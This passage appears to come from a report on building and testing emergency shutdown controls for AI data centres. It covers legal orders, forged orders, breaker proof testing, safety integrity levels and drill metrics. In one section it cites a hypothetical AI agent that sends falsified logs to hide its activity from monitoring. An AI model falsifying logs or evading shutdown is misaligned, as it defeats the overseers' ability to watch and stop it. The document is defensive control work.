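An order naming the AI system would avoid most of this, provided the cloud company has kept the job within its stop group. NC12 allowed for such an order but did not require the minister to prefer it or to weigh the effects on other users. SB 1047 at least required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. A better clause would require the narrowest order likely to work, and would require AI sites to group high-risk workloads so that a narrow order is possible. Whole-building orders would remain available when nobody can tell which servers are involved.

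### False orders and misused ones

In the same debate, another Labour MP, Matt Western, said Norway and Denmark had found that hundreds of buses imported from China contained kill switches, which could have disabled their public transport. A shutdown channel that connects directly to data-centre equipment creates the same kind of weakness. If the government linked one automatic channel to fifty buildings like the example site, anyone who forged an order could turn off 1,500 MW of computers at once, as much load as the Virginia grid lost in July 2024.

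If the channel reaches a person who must call back and ask for a code, the same forgery leads to fifty phone calls and perhaps no shutdowns. The check might delay a genuine order by ten minutes, which is acceptable if an automatic limit on outgoing traffic already guards against theft. The secure channel that NC12 called for should therefore end at a telephone in a staffed room, and the regulations should prohibit connecting it to the breakers.

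A call-back code does not protect against a genuine order given for a bad reason, such as silencing a service that embarrasses the government. Control-room staff cannot judge the minister's motives and should obey an authenticated order. Protection has to come from the threshold for issuing an order, Parliament and the courts. NC12 set no limit on how long a shutdown could last. An automatic expiry after 72 hours would cap the loss at the example site at $2.9 million unless a judge extended the order, and the government would have to go to court to get that extension. A judge would have to be able to act quickly, because a dangerous system could be turned back on if the order lapsed by default. The expiry should therefore end only the legal ban, and the breakers should stay locked until the companies have met their own conditions for a restart.

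## Testing the controls and judging the result

A breaker that has seized since it was last opened can keep a workload running even when the official's shutdown order is genuine, the breaker map is correct and the electrician is well trained. Call-back numbers and emergency passwords can also stop working without any visible sign. Without testing, staff will discover these faults only in an emergency.

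### Hidden failures and the time between tests

Safety engineers call such a fault an undetected dangerous failure. A proof test is meant to reveal these faults so that staff can repair them. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that the chance that such a fault has occurred grows with the time since the last test.

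Suppose a breaker develops hidden faults at a rate of λ (lambda) a year, and that each test finds any fault and staff repair it at once. If tests are T years apart and λT is small, the probability that the breaker has failed rises almost linearly from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore about λT/2.

If λ is 0.02, or one fault in 50 years, yearly tests give an average 1% chance that a breaker is stuck, which is the value of q used for breakers in the earlier calculations. Testing every five years raises the average to 5%, and the chance reaches nearly 10% in the last weeks before a test. A whole-building cut needs all 20 breakers to work. The chance that at least one is stuck is roughly 18% with yearly tests, as calculated earlier, and about 57% with five-yearly tests.

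One successful test is weak evidence that a breaker is reliable. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a component with a fault rate (λ) slightly below 0.02 per year passes about 56 yearly tests before it fails one. Twenty breakers with a λ of 0.02, though, should produce about four faults in ten years, and the chance of finding none is only about 2%. If a site with that many breakers records no faults in ten years, its breakers may be unusually good, or its tests may be missing faults.

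Tests can miss faults, particularly in redundant equipment. If a path has two breakers in series and staff open both together, the current stops even if one is stuck, so each breaker needs its own test. Testing only part of a device also misses some faults. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* describes a shutdown valve that operators can test fully only every four years, with an average failure probability of 3.2%. Moving the valve part of the way every three months reduces this to 1.5%, but even hourly partial tests could not reduce it below 1.4% because they cannot detect some faults. HSE's numbers are illustrative, but the same pattern applies to breakers. If half of a breaker's faults are in the mechanism, and staff test the trip signal monthly but leave the mechanism untested for five years, the average failure probability is still about 2.5%.

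Dual power paths allow fuller tests without stopping any computers. At the example site, an electrician can open the A breaker for one section, confirm that the racks are running on B, close it and then do the same on the B side. The section has no backup during the test. Testing every breaker this way each quarter would reduce the 18% figure to about 5%. The test would be imperfect because the second breaker has to interrupt the section's whole current in a real cut, while each breaker interrupts only its usual half in this test.

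### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety systems that use electrical or programmable equipment, such as emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants and automatic train stops. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* explains that the standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the most demanding. The ranges below come from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024). The last column applies λT/2 to a single breaker with a λ of 0.02.

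| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Time between perfect tests of one breaker |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 1 to 10 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 5 weeks to 1 year |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 4 days to 5 weeks |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 9 hours to 4 days |

With yearly tests, a whole-building cut at the example site would miss even SIL 1. Quarterly tests would bring the breakers within it.

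A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to everything the stop depends on, from the sensor to the device that acts, so engineers add up the failure probabilities of the parts. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of problems, the person on call fails to answer in time 5% of the time, and stopping a job takes four breakers, each with a 1% chance of failure. The total is about 10%, which is the limit for SIL 1. Testing the breakers quarterly would lower it to about 7%. Adding a second person on call, who misses calls independently of the first, would lower it to about 5%, so the landlord and the developer should do that before they spend more on breakers.

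Tests that miss faults can remove much of the margin. In a worked example from The 61508 Association, a pressure shutdown system fails about once in 717 demands if its tests find every fault. It fails about once in 295 demands if the tests find 85% of the hidden faults in the valves, 90% in the sensors and 98% in the electronics.

An operator can use the levels to judge its controls without seeking certification, but a good result from λT/2 is not enough. HSE restricts the formula to controls that people need no more than once a year, and it covers only random faults. Rausand distinguishes these from systematic failures, such as a mistake in a procedure or a program, which recur until someone corrects the cause. Like the earlier formulas, λT/2 does not account for an attacker who disables the breakers. The second edition of the standard is current, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*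 gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third.

### Where outages begin

Records of accidental outages offer some guidance on where to look for faults. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that power problems caused 45% of respondents' most recent significant outages in the Uptime Institute's latest surveys, down from 54% a year earlier. When asked for the most common causes of their power outages, 39% of operators named UPS failures, 34% transfer switches and 28% generators. These devices also determine whether racks stay on after someone disconnects the grid, so a stop test should include them as well as the breakers.

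Staff error contributed to 92% of serious outages and was a major factor in about three in ten. The most common problem, named by 59% of respondents, was staff not following procedures, while 36% named faulty procedures. The night shift should therefore carry out the test from the written procedure, without help, because a test in which the most experienced engineer reads out each step would miss both problems.

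Operators give outside suppliers too little attention. Uptime Institute's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026) attributes about two-thirds of publicly reported outages over nine years to outside IT and data-centre providers. That share is probably inflated, because a cloud company's outage is more likely to make the news than a bank's internal one. But Donnellan and colleagues found that only 39% of operators include systemic risks from third parties in their assessments. At the example site, a drill that involved only the landlord's staff would leave out two of the three companies that have to act.

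These figures are a limited guide to stopping AI. The power percentage comes from 96 respondents, and the analysis does not yet focus on AI sites. It also counts outages, in which computers went off when they should have stayed on. A breaker that would fail to open when needed causes no outage, so it does not appear in such data.

The evidence on the overall trend is also mixed. Half of operators had a significant outage in the past three years, the lowest share since 2020. Yet DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* cites a separate register that shows a sharp rise. Both can be true because a growing industry can have fewer failures per site but more in total.

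### Six tests of rising severity

A site should pass each test before it attempts the next, except that the full cut has to take place before customers arrive.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show | How to limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk exercise: staff talk through an emergency | Unclear authority, missing contacts, how long people take to agree | Whether any equipment works | Mark all documents as an exercise |
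| Notification drill: a real call at an unannounced hour | Whether people answer and can check the code | Whether they would cut the power | Begin every message with "drill" |
| Stop of one job | Whether the job stays off despite automatic restarts | Whether staff could stop it without the control plane | Use a harmless test model |
| Isolation of one cluster | Whether monitoring and out-of-band management survive | Whether computation has stopped | Post someone at the switches to reconnect the cables |
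| Power cut to one row | Whether both paths open, and whether servers stay off when power returns | Whether the generator lockout and other building-wide controls work | Move other customers' jobs first and have spare parts ready |
| Full cut before the site enters service | Whether every source can be isolated, and how long the batteries really last | The effects of ageing, later alterations and real workloads | Use electric heaters in place of servers and agree a time with the utility |

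Testing the full cut costs much less before the site opens than afterwards. The Uptime Institute's assessors run a live test in which they cut the power to check that the load stays on. The same crew could then open all 20 breakers to check that the load goes off. The utility needs notice, as with any large disconnection. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that data centres dropped 3 GW of load from a large American grid within seconds in 2026, a hundred times the example site's load.

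Once the site is open, staff can test one section at a time. Turning off a section's 2,000 chips for two hours costs $8,000 in computing, so testing all ten sections every year costs $80,000. Testing them every five years would save $64,000 a year but give hidden faults five times as long to build up. Section-by-section tests don't cover controls that serve the whole building. Staff should repeat the full cut after major electrical work, at least on the parts that have changed.

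A test can also create false confidence. If everyone knows the date, engineers tend to repair things the week before, so the test measures a site in unusually good condition. Two or three managers should know the time and have the authority to call off the drill, but the people on duty should not be told when it will happen. A separate code word should signal a real emergency that begins during the drill.

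### Whole-site tests that operators have published

In 2014 Facebook turned off an entire data centre for a day, having run smaller drills first. The head of engineering, Jay Parikh, described it as "tens of megawatts of power" (Data Center Knowledge, *Facebook Turned Off Entire Data Center to Test Resiliency*, 2014). Parikh later argued that a product launch was no reason to postpone a drill, because launches are when nobody knows how the software will respond (Data Center Knowledge, 2016).

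The 2014 test was probably an orderly shutdown rather than a sudden loss of power. @Scale (2023), a conference page from the same company, now called Meta, acknowledges that about ten years of "storm" drills on whole regions (groups of neighbouring data centres) had never tested readiness for a power failure. Meta (2026) reports that the company has since tested this. Engineers began with regions that had not yet opened, moved on to the smallest working ones, and finally cut power to large regions running storage, data-warehouse and AI workloads. They made no preparations just before each cut, so that it would resemble a real failure.

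Meta found one fault that would matter in a deliberate stop. Its control plane signals services to shut down, but the signal also shut down parts of the control plane itself, so some services never received it and kept running with nothing to stop them. Meta now lets the control plane ignore power-related signals. An operator who copied this fix would have to turn off the control plane separately at the end of a secure halt.

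Other companies have also tested losing a site. *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness* (Hardson-Hurley, Delinger and Pham, 2022) describes how Dropbox disconnected its San Jose data centre from the company's network on 18 November 2021, after more than a year of preparation. Dropbox had cut short an earlier test near Dallas because unplugging one building disrupted the service worldwide. Engineers had overlooked that building's links with a second one nearby. Lalak (2025) describes five years of drills at Allegro, a Polish online marketplace, that take a whole data centre offline and include physically shutting down and restarting servers. Cloudflare had never cut off its whole main site before the 2023 outage, and Prince and colleagues treat the second power failure there as an unplanned test of the company's repairs.

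All of these tests were designed to show whether a service could survive without a site. No operator appears to have published a full-shutdown test of a large AI site that checked whether the workload stopped everywhere and stayed off. Meta's test comes closest, but Meta gives no megawatts, times or pass criteria, and it counts a service that continues elsewhere as a success. AI companies disclose even less about their own drills. In its assessment of AI companies' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that one company held at least one full live emergency drill in the previous year. The company also said it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, which would be far too slow to stop a theft that takes minutes. OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill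 switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Automatic procedures need the same tests as manual ones, because a wrong setting can disable them just as a missed phone call can disable a manual procedure.

### What to record

The companies should agree on the measures and limits before the drill, because afterwards they may be tempted to relax a limit they narrowly missed. These measures and limits would suit the example site.

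| Measure | Definition | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to last machine off | From the order until no machine at any site is running the workload | 20 minutes |
| Share of load stopped | The part of the workload's original power use that has ended by the time limit, less any power it uses elsewhere | 100% |
| Unwatched minutes | Time during which any copy runs without a working monitor | 5 minutes |
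| Unplanned restarts | Copies or jobs that start after the order, counted for 24 hours | None |
| Harm to other tenants | Other customers' jobs that the stop interrupts | None |

The first measure should end when the machines stop, which may be after the breaker opens. In the racks that Meta (2021) describes, batteries keep the servers running for 90 seconds after the main supply fails.

The readings also need to come from instruments that the workload cannot alter. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that sends falsified logs to the company running it, so that the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Readings from a portable meter clamped around the cables, taken by someone who works for none of the three companies, would be much harder to falsify than those on a control-room screen.

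### A drill at the example site

Suppose the three companies hold an unannounced drill at 2:00 am. A harmless test model is running on 500 servers in two sections, which draw 5 MW. The developer orders it stopped at every site. The organisers have secretly blocked the cloud company's access to one section so that the landlord has to act too. The results are invented.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | The developer demands the stop |
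| 2:05 | The cloud company has ended the job on 250 servers and switched them off; the other 250 do not respond |
| 2:07 | A failover rule that nobody froze starts two copies of the model on eight servers at East |
| 2:10 | The cloud company's time limit expires, and the developer calls the landlord |
| 2:14 | The landlord finishes checking the call |
| 2:15 | An electrician opens the section's A breaker |
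| 2:16 | The B breaker sticks |
| 2:19 | The electrician has opened the three row breakers below it, and the last of the 500 servers goes off |
| 2:21 | The developer's staff notice the copies at East and begin monitoring them |
| 2:29 | Staff at East end both copies |

The result depends on whether the companies count East.

| Measure | Limit | Example site alone | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to last machine off | 20 minutes | 19 minutes | 29 minutes |
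| Share of load stopped | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Unwatched minutes | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| Unplanned restarts | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Other tenants' jobs interrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The drill fails because the order covered every site, and the 1.6% of the load still running at the time limit was enough for two complete copies of the model. If the observers had recorded only the example site, they would have reported a pass on all five measures. The companies should not average the results, because uninterrupted service for the other tenants does not make up for a model that restarted.

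The failover rule at East caused all four missed limits. The cloud company should add that rule to the list of automation to freeze and then repeat the one-job test, which needs no power cut. The test's 500 servers cost $8,000 an hour in total, so the company can afford to repeat it within days.

The stuck breaker caused none of the missed limits, but it used up three of the landlord's ten minutes. If both of the section's breakers had gone a year without a test, the chance that at least one would stick was about 4% at the assumed fault rate. This could have been bad luck, or the real rate could be higher than assumed. The landlord should test the other 18 breakers before the next drill. If they have also gone a year without a test, the chance that two or more are stuck is only about 5% at the assumed rate, so finding that many would suggest a shared fault or a λ well above 0.02.
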